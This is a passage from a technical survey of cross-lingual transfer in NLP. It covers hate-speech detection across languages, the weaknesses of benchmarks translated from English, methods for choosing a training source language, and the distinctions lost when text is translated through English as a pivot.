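Teaching the model other tasks in the target language has had mixed results. Montariol and colleagues trained XLM-R on hate-speech labels in one language while also training it to judge the sentiment of tweets and find names in all three languages. For hate speech against immigrants, the average score in the other languages rose from 0.616 to 0.641. For hate speech against women, it fell from 0.549 to 0.502. Sentiment training alone lowered the Spanish-to-Italian score on hate speech against women by almost 0.10. One possible reason is that sentiment labels teach the model to treat swearing as negative, but a negative tweet, such as a complaint about a washing machine, isn't necessarily hateful.

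The same team also used HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences that each target one feature of hateful or harmless language. Models trained in another language lost the most against local models, those trained in the test language, on sentences with slurs. They scored 0.15 lower when trained on hate against immigrants and 0.17 lower when trained on hate against women. On sentences with profanity, the transferred models for hate against women scored 0.18 higher than the local ones. This seems to contradict Nozza's explanation, but local models may have learned from the tweets that swearing is a sign of harmlessness, which would mislead them when a hateful sentence contains a swear word.

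Labelled examples in the target language are more reliable. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, fine-tuned XLM-T on between 10 and 2,000 local examples in five languages. In some runs, they first trained it on 20,000 English examples. These are some of the macro-F1 scores, averaged over ten random samples of each size:

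| Local examples | Spanish only | English, then Spanish | Italian only | English, then Italian | Arabic only | English, then Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

English training helps a lot when there are only 20 local examples and hardly at all when there are 2,000. The first 200 local examples bring most of the improvement. For Spanish after English training, Röttger and colleagues fitted this curve, where *N* is the number of Spanish examples:

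macro-F1 ≈ 0.554 + 0.036 ln *N*

Each doubling of *N* adds about 0.025 (0.036 × ln 2), whether it means labelling 20 more tweets or 1,000. The researchers therefore recommend labelling a small set first, then deciding whether to continue.

However, a model can score higher on local tweets by adapting to one collection rather than learning local norms. As the number of Arabic examples grew from 20 to 2,000, the English-trained model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.70 on tweets from the same Arabic collection. On the Arabic version of HateCheck, its score fell from 0.60 to 0.31 because it increasingly labelled everything harmless. Only 22.5% of the tweets in the Arabic collection are hateful, which may have encouraged this.

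### Offensive language in Chinese

In *Cross-Cultural Transfer Learning for Chinese Offensive Language Detection*, Zhou, Cabello and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of culture and language. They trained models on Chinese, Korean or English data and tested them all on Chinese comments. They then translated the Chinese and Korean data into English and repeated the experiment with models built for English. The scores are F1 values from 0 to 100, which combine the share of offensive comments that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

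| Training data | Original languages (XLM-R) | Everything in English (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Korean | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| English | 28.9 | 26.7 |

The differences are almost the same when all the text is in English, so poor matching between the vectors of different languages cannot be the main cause. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Korean data transfer better because Korean and Chinese ideas of what is offensive are more alike.

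Their experiment does not establish this, because the English data also have a stricter label. The Chinese and Korean annotators marked offensive language, which Jiang and Zubiaga's (2024) survey of 67 papers, *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection*, defines as anything that may upset or annoy people. The English annotators marked hate speech, which the survey defines as language that incites discrimination, hostility or violence against a group. A model trained on the stricter label will miss many comments that are merely offensive, even if the two cultures agree completely. The topics differ too, since the English tweets concern immigrants and women, while the Chinese comments also include insults about people's home regions, where the English-trained model did worst.

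The difference in labels may also explain why the Chinese study conflicts with Röttger and colleagues, who found that English training helps most when there are few examples in the local language. In the Chinese study, English training hurt performance when there were fewer than about 50 Chinese examples and helped only above that number. Röttger and colleagues had chosen only datasets with matching definitions of hate.

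Newer models show a similar weakness. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) tested models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in 14 languages and found that open abuse transfers well but allusions to local history or culture transfer poorly. The paper presents the role of culture as a hypothesis.

### Why tests translated from English hide the problem

XNLI and other tests translated from English seldom contain local expressions such as *porca puttana*. They also keep the English labels, even where speakers of another language would answer differently. The same is true of a hate-speech test with identical examples in six languages. Montariol and colleagues point out that this test leaves out the variation between languages that they wanted to study.

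MMLU, the 57-subject English exam on which Global-MMLU is based, shows how large this bias can be. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 200 annotators examined 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the culture tags they assigned, 86.5% were Western and 1.1% African. Of the region tags, 84.9% were for North America or Europe.

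The nearly equal scores of Claude Fable 5.2 in Yoruba and English therefore show that the model can answer largely Western questions in Yoruba. They are little evidence of whether it understands what matters to Yoruba speakers.

Singh and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for questions that depend on culture and questions that do not. They ranked 14 models on each group and compared each ranking with the one for all 2,850 questions. On average, 5.7 models changed rank on the cultural questions and 3.4 on the others. Part of this difference is expected because the cultural questions make up only 28% of the full set and so influence the overall ranking less. More importantly, the cultural questions are still translations about mostly Western subjects, so separating them shows how much a test depends on culture but does not add questions about the missing cultures.

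Questions that test local knowledge have to be written or collected locally. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries, including school exams, professional licences and driving tests. The team classified 18.8% of the questions as concerning local laws or procedures, 16.4% as cultural and 34.4% as independent of region. Answers to the remaining 30.4% may depend on local practice. These shares are approximate because the team classified whole exams, not individual questions.

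A model's score in a language can depend heavily on whether the questions were written locally or translated from English. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had people write 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages and translated questions between English and the other 30. For the best of the 11 models they tested, scores on the local and translated questions could differ by more than 20 points. Some languages also appeared much easier or harder depending on which kind they used.

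Translated tests are still useful for some purposes. In October 2026, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared translated MMLU with seven locally written tests, using 29 models. They measured how similarly two tests rank the models with Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

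The 29 models form 406 pairs. A τ of 0.89 means that the two tests rank about 384 pairs in the same order and 22 in the opposite order. At a τ of 0.51, about 307 pairs are in the same order and 99 in the opposite order. The last column shows whether the translated score helps to predict the local one after allowing for the model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language.

| Locally written test | τ with translated MMLU | Does the translated score help? |
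|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and medical licensing exams | 0.89 | Yes |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | Yes |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | Yes |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | Yes |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | Uncertain |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | Uncertain |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | No significant help |

Translated MMLU is a good substitute for a local test that covers similar school subjects. It can also work for tests with a lot of local content, such as the Norwegian quiz. It works worst for facts about Sweden, but that test is also the only one where models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Thellmann and colleagues cannot tell whether the subject matter or the answer format causes the difference. They also tested only five languages of northern Europe, where local school subjects may be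 closer to those in MMLU than they are elsewhere.

Two tests can rank models similarly and still give them different scores. If every model scored 20 points lower on local questions than on translated ones, τ would be 1, but the translated test would show none of that loss. A translated test may therefore be good enough for a developer choosing between two models, but measuring how well a model serves Swedes requires a test with local questions.

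A high score on a local exam may depend heavily on general knowledge and reasoning. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compares three large open models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Scores on INCLUDE followed scores on a harder English version of MMLU. The reasoning versions did much better on INCLUDE, but users did not rate their multilingual answers correspondingly higher.

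Exams also mostly test facts, so a model could pass an Italian history exam and still misread *porca puttana* as an insult. Testing for that error requires text that Italians wrote for their own purposes, labels from people who know how the phrase is used, and a sample not collected by searching for swear words.

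## Is English the best language to train on?

Most of the failures described so far came from models trained on English labels, so another source language might avoid some of them. But the closest language is not always the best alternative. Models trained on Spanish did even worse than those trained on English at detecting Italian hate speech against women.

Researchers usually train on English because it has the most labelled data, not because anyone has shown that it transfers best. Popular benchmarks have reinforced this habit. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out that two collections of multilingual tests, XTREME and XGLUE, provided training data only in English, even where the original datasets also had it in other languages. One of these datasets was TyDi QA, a set of questions that people wrote in 11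 languages.

### Languages that beat English

Turc and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and mT5, a multilingual model from Google that generates text, on one source language at a time. They scored how well a source language *S* transfers to a target language *T* with a ratio:

*Z*(*S* → *T*) = score on *T* after training on *S* / score on *T* after training on *T*

On XNLI, for example, when mBERT is trained on English, its score in German is 92.2% of what it gets when trained on German, but its score in Thai is only 80.5% of what it gets when trained on Thai. The table shows this ratio for English, averaged over all the test languages, and how many percentage points higher or lower it is for other source languages. The paraphrase task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

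| Source language | Inference, mBERT | Inference, mT5 | Paraphrase, mBERT | Paraphrase, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.3 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +1.8 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Bulgarian | +0.6 | +3.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 | not tested | not tested |

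German beats English in every column, and its advantage extends to unrelated languages. With mBERT on XNLI, Thai gained more from German training than any other target except German itself. But the best source language depends on the model, since Chinese and Bulgarian are among the best for mT5 but unremarkable for mBERT.

On question answering, training mBERT on Russian beat training it on English by 2.8 points on average across eight other languages, but with mT5, Russian did 4.2 points worse. The test may favor English, because some answers are untranslated English names such as "Lady Gaga", which make up 9.4% of the Greek answers. Pre-training also matters. When Turc and colleagues used a version of mT5 pre-trained on far less text, with an equal share for each language, Russian moved 1.6 points ahead of English.

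### Why a translation can beat the original

The German and Russian training sets were machine translations of the English ones. It is surprising that they transfer better, since translation adds errors and no new information.

Turc and colleagues checked whether German and Russian beat English as training languages because of some side effect of machine translation. They trained some models on XNLI's professionally translated test questions and others on machine translations of the same questions. German beat English by 1.2 points with human translations and 0.6 with machine translations, while Russian beat it by 0.6 and 0.7 points respectively. Machine translation therefore has no advantage over human translation. But English was the only language whose training text was not translated, so the comparison cannot show whether translation of either kind helps.

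An earlier experiment suggests that it does. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) translated English inference data into Spanish or Finnish, translated it back into English, and trained XLM-R on each version. The last column shows accuracy on 2,490 new questions that Spanish speakers wrote in Spanish.

| Training data | XNLI, 15 languages | XNLI, Spanish | Questions written in Spanish |
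|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 81.0 | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| English, translated to Spanish and back | 83.1 | 87.1 | 81.4 |
| English, translated to Finnish and back | 83.2 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Spanish translation | 82.9 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Finnish translation | 83.4 | 87.1 | 81.1 |

Training on English that has been translated into another language and back raises XNLI scores by about 2 points. Training on Spanish or Finnish translations raises them by as much, so the gain does not require a new language. The gain almost disappears on test questions originally written in Spanish. Translated training data evidently help because XNLI is itself a translation.

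Artetxe and colleagues trace the effect to shared words. In the original English data, when two sentences share many words, the first often implies the second, and models learn to rely on this. XNLI's translators worked on each sentence separately, so *boy* in both sentences might become *niño* in one and *chico* in the other. A model trained on translations sees fewer shared words, so it relies on them less. On an English test designed to mislead models with shared words, XLM-R scored 67.3% after training on the original data and 76.7% after training on data translated to Finnish and back. But its score on a test of opposites such as *hot* and *cold* fell from 78.4% to 60.6%, so translated data are not better in general.

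This probably explains much of German's lead on XNLI. Turc and colleagues did not compare German with back-translated English, so it is unclear how much of the lead is due to the language itself. In another comparison, they translated TyDi QA questions originally written in Finnish into English, German and Russian, so the English was a translation too. With the standard mT5, English transferred best, 2.1 points ahead of the original Finnish, 4.8 ahead of German and 10.2 ahead of Russian.

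### The best source changes with the task

Dolicki and Spanakis (2021), in *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned XLM-R on every available language for three tasks and listed the three best source languages for each target language. For Bulgarian, the best source was French for part-of-speech tagging, Russian for finding names and Thai for inference. Some of these rankings depend on very small differences. On Bulgarian inference, the model scored 75.9% when trained on Thai, 75.1% when trained on Russian and 74.7% when trained on Bulgarian itself.

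In their lists, English is among the top three sources for 9 of 27 targets in part-of-speech tagging, 1 of 36 in finding names and none of 14 in inference. If all sources were equally good, each would be in the top three for about three targets per task. The inference result fits the explanation based on translation, because the training data for all the other languages in that task are translated. The result for names does not, since the training data for that task come from each language's own Wikipedia. English can therefore be a poor source for other reasons too.

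### Hate speech in 14 languages

Bokaei and colleagues also used data that people had written in each language. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on each of 14 languages and tested each version in all 14. The English-trained version reached a macro-F1 of 78 out of 100 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German. The versions trained on those languages scored 94, 90 and 90, so training on English worked much less well than training on the target language, even when the two were closely related.

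Persian had the smallest training set, which makes it a good test of whether a foreign dataset can replace a small local one. Bokaei and colleagues write that Arabic and Indonesian training beat Persian training on Persian, but their scores show at best a tie:

| Training language | Training examples | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 75 | 82 |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 80 | 73 | 75 |
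| Indonesian | 9,005 | 79 | 73 | 75 |
| English | 9,000 | 56 | 55 | 60 |

Arabic and Indonesian are still far better sources than English when the amount of data is the same. To find out why some pairs work better than others, Bokaei and colleagues correlated the scores for all pairs of different languages with three properties of each pair. Linguistic similarity was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Overlap in the years when the posts were collected came next, at 0.35 for pairs with known dates, and the difference in dataset size had a correlation of −0.19.

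A correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. By the same measure of similarity, English is slightly closer to Persian (0.63) than Indonesian is (0.58), yet training on Indonesian produced a score on Persian 23 points higher than training on English did. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may explain such cases, but they did not measure it.

The datasets are another possible cause. They differ in topic, platform and definition of hate, so a low score may reflect a change of dataset more than a change of language. The English, French, Spanish and German data all come from one compilation, and the English and French sets have the same labels and definition. This may partly explain why these four languages transfer well to each other.

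Training on several related languages worked better than training on one. Bokaei and colleagues grouped languages that transferred well to each other, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali, and trained one model on each group. These models scored an average of 2.9 points higher than models trained only on the test language, according to the paper's results table, though its text gives 5.62. Training one model on all 14 languages raised the Spanish score by 5 points but lowered the Persian and Malay scores by 16.

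The gains from grouping may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the groups using scores on the same test sets. They also left out one language at a time and found that training on Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian together gave a score of 83 on Persian, 3 points above training on Persian itself. This check should be treated with caution because its baselines for Hindi and Bengali are 80 and 70, while those in the main results are 85 and 79.

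### One language or many?

Training on several languages usually also means training on more data, and *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* separates the effects of the two. It covers 28 languages and two kinds of task about word senses. In the main one, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as *date* in one about a romantic evening and one about a calendar.

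A model trained on all the languages at first seemed to have an advantage on one of the four test collections, but it had learned from 122,400 examples, compared with 15,100 for the English-trained model. The researchers therefore cut the multilingual, English, French and German training sets to 8,750 examples each, but left the Hindi and Chinese sets, which were too small to cut. They also removed the test language from the multilingual training set to make the comparison zero-shot. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy in per cent, with two test sets each for French and Chinese, and guessing would give 50%.

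| Training data | German | French A | French B | Hindi | Chinese A | Chinese B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many languages, without the test language | 67.6 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| English only | 69.3 | 84.1 | 65.6 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| The test language only | 74.1 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 88.9 | 70.8 | 69.4 |

English alone did at least as well as the mixture on every test. Two of the differences are tiny, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the safe conclusion is that the mixture had no advantage. The earlier advantage came from more data and from labels in the test languages.

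Training on English also beat training on French by 10 points on one of the French tests. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* suggests two reasons, which the experiments could not separate. The English examples may be of better quality, and XLM-R was pre-trained on more English than any other language. For at least one of the other models tested, German was the best single source.

These findings are consistent with the gains from related languages in hate-speech detection, because Bokaei and colleagues chose languages already known to transfer well to each other and did not hold the total amount of data constant.

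### Predicting the best source

Testing every source language takes a lot of computation, and is impossible where no labelled test data exist. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, therefore built LangRank, a program that predicts which sources will work best. They trained models on many pairs of languages, recorded the scores, and then trained a set of decision trees to reproduce the ranking of sources for each target. The trees use the size of the datasets, the variety of their vocabulary, the words they share, and six measures of distance between the languages, such as geography and family relationship.

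To evaluate the top three suggestions, the team gave each a value γ of 10 if it was truly the best source, 9 if it was second best, and so on down to 0 for anything below tenth. They then computed:

*G* = (2^γ₁ − 1)/log₂ 2 + (2^γ₂ − 1)/log₂ 3 + (2^γ₃ − 1)/log₂ 4

The final score is *G* as a percentage of its value for a perfect list. The measure is strict. Swapping the two best source languages in a perfect list lowers the score to 87, and a list that starts with the fifth-best source and includes no others from the top ten scores only 4.

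| Method of ranking | Translation | Linking names to an encyclopedia | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest dataset | 3.7 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 24.8 |
| Closest language family | 24.2 | 50.9 | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| Most shared words | 28.6 | 30.7 | 13.4 | 52.3 |
| LangRank, all features | 51.1 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 65.0 |

Choosing a training language by dataset size alone works badly, but size was one of the features that LangRank used most for translation and tagging. Size helps to choose between languages once their closeness to the target language is taken into account. In one of the decision trees for translating Galician, close relatives ranked high regardless of dataset size.

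LangRank's features don't measure how well a particular model represents each language. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) uses the model's own vectors instead. For each word piece in unlabelled target-language text, its method, NN-Rank, finds the five nearest word pieces in the source datasets. The dataset that supplies the most neighbours ranks first. For French *probablement*, the neighbours include Italian *probabilmente* and English *likely*.

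With the largest pool of source languages, mBERT's tagging accuracy averaged 73.4% across NN-Rank's top five suggestions and 58.7% across LangRank's. For finding names, the difference was only 2.5 points. NN-Rank's rankings were almost as good with just 25 unlabelled examples as with the full data. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect NN-Rank to do worse for languages that the model represents poorly, which are often the ones that most need help.

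Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared several methods on ten tasks. They measured how much accuracy a choice costs relative to the best available source:

loss = 100 × (best score − score with the chosen source) / best score

If the best source gives 80 and English gives 60, choosing English costs 25%. These are average losses for XLM-R:

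| Choice of source | Topics, 185 languages | Topics, 762 languages | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always English | 13.0 | 44.9 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 35.8 |
| Closest language family | 23.9 | 63.1 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 32.1 |
| Smallest average of six distances | 27.9 | 29.9 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Decision trees, as in LangRank | 24.9 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 14.5 | 23.8 |

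English is the best choice in the first column and one of the worst in some of the others. For targets with a moderate amount of data, always choosing English lost less than any other approach. For low-resource targets, the loss from always choosing English was 20 points higher than for high-resource ones with XLM-R and 32 points higher with mT5. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a 10-point difference is a larger share of a low score than of a high one. The decision trees had no such gap. They also beat NN-Rank in 12 of 18 comparisons, although NN-Rank was limited to Bible verses in those comparisons.

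Decision trees need transfer results from other languages on the same task. When there are none, Ng and colleagues recommend averaging the distances, which requires no training. They tested only XLM-R and mT5, so it is uncertain how well either method would work for current generative models.

### A closer language or a larger dataset?

When two datasets are similar in size and quality, the one in the language closer to the target language is usually the better choice, as long as closeness is judged on more than grammar. The decision is harder when the English dataset is much larger.

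The word-sense experiments give a rough estimate of how much dataset size affects accuracy. Cutting the German training set from 54,700 examples to 8,750, or about 2.6 halvings, lowered XLM-R's average accuracy by 2% to 7%, depending on the test. That is roughly 1% to 3% per halving. At that rate, a dataset ten times larger would raise accuracy by about 3% to 9%. This could outweigh a small advantage such as German's 2-point lead over English on XNLI, but not the 24-point gap between Arabic and English training on Persian hate speech. The rate will differ between tasks and shrink as datasets grow, so developers should measure it on their own task.

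A large dataset also cannot make up for labels made for a different task, such as using English labels for hatred of groups to find ordinary insults in Chinese. A small set of local labels may be more useful than either alternative. In all three models that Bokaei and colleagues tested, training on 2,060 Persian examples worked at least as well as training on 9,005 Arabic ones.

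## What is lost when text is translated through English?

If a model seems unlikely to transfer well from English to Italian, a developer can instead use translate-test, which translates the Italian text into English and gives it to an English classifier. Translation services also use English as a pivot between two other languages, usually because each has more parallel data with English than with the other. Some models pivot through English without being instructed to. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reasoning models that may translate Irish into Chinese by way of English.

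People can read and check an English text, which they can't do with a model's internal vectors. Partly for this reason, *Towards cross-cultural study of folksong lyrics with machine translation* (2026) compared songs through English translations, which native speakers who knew the songs then evaluated.

### From *tú* to *you* to *Sie*

Spanish speakers typically address a friend as *tú* and a stranger as *usted*. English uses *you* for both, but German requires a choice between *du* and *Sie*.

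| Spoken to | Spanish | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | *¿Dónde estás tú?* | Where are you? | *Wo bist du?* |
| A stranger | *¿Dónde está usted?* | Where are you? | *Wo sind Sie?* |

A program that receives only the English sentence has to guess. Let *t*(*x*) be the English translation of a sentence *x*, and let *g* be the next step, such as translation into German. Then:

if *t*(*x*₁) = *t*(*x*₂), then *g*(*t*(*x*₁)) = *g*(*t*(*x*₂))

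Both Spanish sentences get the same German translation, so one translation is wrong. If 70% of such sentences use *tú*, the best strategy is to write *du* every time, which is right 70% of the time. Choosing *du* at random in 70% of cases would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). No improvement to *g* can raise accuracy above 70%, because its English input doesn't show whether the Spanish used *tú*.

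The same limit applies to a classifier that judges how polite the Spanish is, but not to one that only identifies the topic, because the topic does not depend on the pronoun.

Of the 51 languages in *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of requests to virtual assistants, 21 have a formal and an informal "you", and another eight have more than two levels of formality.

### Ways to keep the distinction

The limit applies only if the next step works from the English sentence alone. Other sentences may reveal the relationship between the speakers. "Where are you, sir?" calls for the formal *Sie*, and "Where are you, honey?" calls for the informal *du*. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) lists other English words that give such clues, including "officer", "dad" and "dude".

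Translation systems do not always use context well. *DiaBLa* (2019) tested two systems on dialogues between English and French speakers, where *you* can become *tu* or *vous*. The system that translated each sentence separately repeated the pronoun of the previous sentence in 57% of cases, compared with 51% expected from random choice in the same proportions. The system that also used the previous sentence reached 65%.

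Human translators need context too. For *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) gave translators whole paragraphs to work from, with notes on the people involved, the tone and the level of formality.

The first translator can also record the missing information. *Spanish Abstract Meaning Representation* (2022), a scheme for writing down what sentences mean, adds a politeness tag to *usted*. A pivot system could attach a similar tag to *you*. In *Using natural language prompts for machine translation* (2022), adding a short English prompt made Google Translate use the formal pronoun in Spanish.

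A longer or more specific paraphrase can preserve a distinction that English would otherwise lose. English *you* does not distinguish one person from several, and *Yall should read this!* (2019) shows a Hebrew translation that was wrong with "you" but correct with "you guys". But "you guys" is informal, so a paraphrase that preserves number may change the tone.

### Would another pivot language do better?

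A pivot that marks the same distinctions as the source and target languages can preserve them. *Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023) tested this with the speaker's gender. In Spanish, a woman says *me sentí alienada* and a man says *me sentí alienado*, but in English both say "I felt alienated". French and Italian also mark the difference.

They translated talks between French and Italian through English, German or Spanish. They also had the same models translate directly, although the training data contained no French–Italian pairs. The table shows the percentage of gendered words about the speaker that were translated as the expected word in the correct gender. A synonym counted as a failure, so the scores understate how often the gender was right.

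| Pivot language | Through the pivot, women | Through the pivot, men | Directly, women | Directly, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| German | 18.4 | 49.8 | 15.1 | 51.1 |
| Spanish | 29.4 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 50.6 |

A Spanish pivot preserves feminine forms better than an English one. German does not help, even though its nouns have gender, probably because its predicate adjectives have no gender ending. For example, *Ich fühlte mich entfremdet* ("I felt alienated") is the same whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

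The loss of gender information in English is only part of the problem, because the models tend to produce masculine forms with or without English as a pivot. Direct translation does almost as badly for women as translation through English, even though the source sentence marks gender. The test was small, with 64 sentences spoken by women and 56 by men in each language.

The best pivot also depends on which languages people and models know well. Alastruey and colleagues used Spanish instead of English for Mískito and K'iche', two languages of Central America, because many of their speakers are more proficient in Spanish. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) reports that going through Italian improved translation from Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy, by up to 2.15 points on chrF++. This metric measures overlap with a reference translation on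 a 100-point scale.

A pivot can also introduce features that the source language lacks. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (November 2026) reported an experiment in which models had to work out the grammar of languages from enciphered text, with or without a translation. When the translation was in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages without this order as verb-final, compared with 15% when it had no translation. An English translation seems more helpful, but largely because the correct answer is also true of English in 62% of cases.

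### Two uncles, one English word

Lexical gaps provide a direct test of whether the loss comes from English itself or from poor translation. Farsi has separate words for a father's brother (*amoo*) and a mother's brother (*daei*), but English speakers usually call both "uncle". Ebrahimi and von der Wense (2024), in *Zero-Shot vs. Translation-Based Cross-Lingual Transfer*, built simple questions around such words in Farsi, Hindi, Vietnamese, Catalan and German.

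In one question, the speaker's *amoo* is named Sena and the *daei* is named Ali, and the task is to name the *amoo*. The answer is Sena, but if both words are translated as "uncle", the question has no clear answer. In another, the *amoo* is named Sena, only the *daei*'s favourite food is given, and the task is to name the *daei*. That question is unanswerable, but after the same translation "Sena" appears to be correct.

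Each question offered two answers and "not answerable". Language models answered each question in the original language, in machine-translated English, and in an *oracle translation*, an English version that spells out every relationship ("paternal uncle"). Answering in the original language is the zero-shot method here, although the models had general instruction training rather than training on labelled English examples of this task. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent on questions where two relatives share an English word, with answerable questions first in each cell and unanswerable ones second.

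| Language | Original language | Oracle English | NLLB translation | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 79 / 48 | 99 / 85 | 67 / 51 | 39 / 34 |
| Hindi | 91 / 69 | 99 / 91 | 54 / 76 | 38 / 35 |
| Vietnamese | 83 / 46 | 100 / 94 | 20 / 43 | 30 / 15 |
| Catalan | 99 / 85 | 100 / 95 | 25 / 15 | 23 / 8 |
| German | 99 / 98 | 100 / 95 | 22 / 23 | 26 / 9 |

GPT-3.5 usually did better in the original language than with machine translation, and best with the oracle. Across all the questions, including those without a conflict, GPT-3.5 scored higher with the oracle than in the original language by 23 points in Farsi, 14 in Hindi and 26 in Vietnamese, but by less than half a point in German.

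Machine translation fails badly even for German and Catalan, whose words for relatives correspond almost one-to-one to the English ones. The exception in German is "cousin", which is *Cousin* for a male and *Cousine* for a female. This is the only German pair in the dataset that shares an English word, so all the difficult German questions depend on it. A single distinction missing from English can therefore make translation fail a test if every question depends on it, but the scores do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary text.

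In some cases, models scored higher on translated text than on the original. Translating with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, raised the score on unanswerable Hindi questions from 69% to 76%. Ebrahimi and von der Wense suggest that mistranslations can make two sentences look less related, which makes it easier to see that a question has no answer. On answerable questions about conflicting relatives, BLOOM-Z, whose training on instructions included no Farsi, answered 55% correctly in Farsi and 76% after NLLB had translated them.

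The oracle result shows that English can express the necessary distinctions. The machine translations lost them because the programs used the usual word, "uncle", instead of the more precise "paternal uncle". However, part of the oracle's advantage is unrelated to lexical gaps, because GPT-3.5 is better at English generally. The oracle raised the model's Vietnamese score from 80% to 98% even on answerable questions without a conflict.

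### Why a good translation may still be too vague

"Uncle" is normally a good translation of the Farsi word *amoo* (paternal uncle). A translator needs to specify the side of the family only when another uncle appears or a question depends on it. To see whether people specify it unprompted, Ebrahimi and von der Wense asked 11 bilinguals to translate Farsi passages, telling them only to preserve the meaning. Five of the six who saw passages requiring the distinction early on used specific terms such as "paternal uncle". Of the five who began with passages where "uncle" was sufficient, only two later switched to specific terms, one of them halfway through.

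With further training, NLLB learned the terms in the training examples almost perfectly, but not the general rule of being specific when two relatives conflict. On pairs of Farsi sentences with unfamiliar terms, its accuracy rose from 7% to 19% after 100 training steps, then fell to zero after 1,000. GPT-3.5, given one worked example, translated both terms correctly 12% of the time. All these systems date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may do better.

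One remedy is to let the task influence the translation. *T3L* (2023) does this by training a translator and a classifier together. The translator gives the classifier a "soft" translation, which keeps the probabilities of different English words instead of selecting one, so training can use the classifier's errors to adjust the translator. This method outperformed a competitive baseline on three classification datasets, but *T3L* did not test it on lexical gaps.

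Another is to identify the problematic words in advance. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, reasoned that a word with no single-word equivalent should have no close neighbour in the other language. They took the vectors of Korean and English emotion adjectives from models trained on both languages and found each word's nearest neighbour using this score:

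*s*(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

Here *r* is a word's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Subtracting it keeps a word that is close to almost everything from looking like a good match.

Gap words generally had lower scores, as expected. A classifier based on the scores from several models ranked a random gap word above a random ordinary word 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. It found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and all 27 English ones except *lovesick*.

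The method also flags many words that do have an equivalent, so a bilingual still has to check the results, but has fewer words to check. Jung and colleagues tested only emotion adjectives in one pair of languages. They also chose the classifier's settings using the same few gap words, so the classifier may do worse on new ones.

### When translating into English helps

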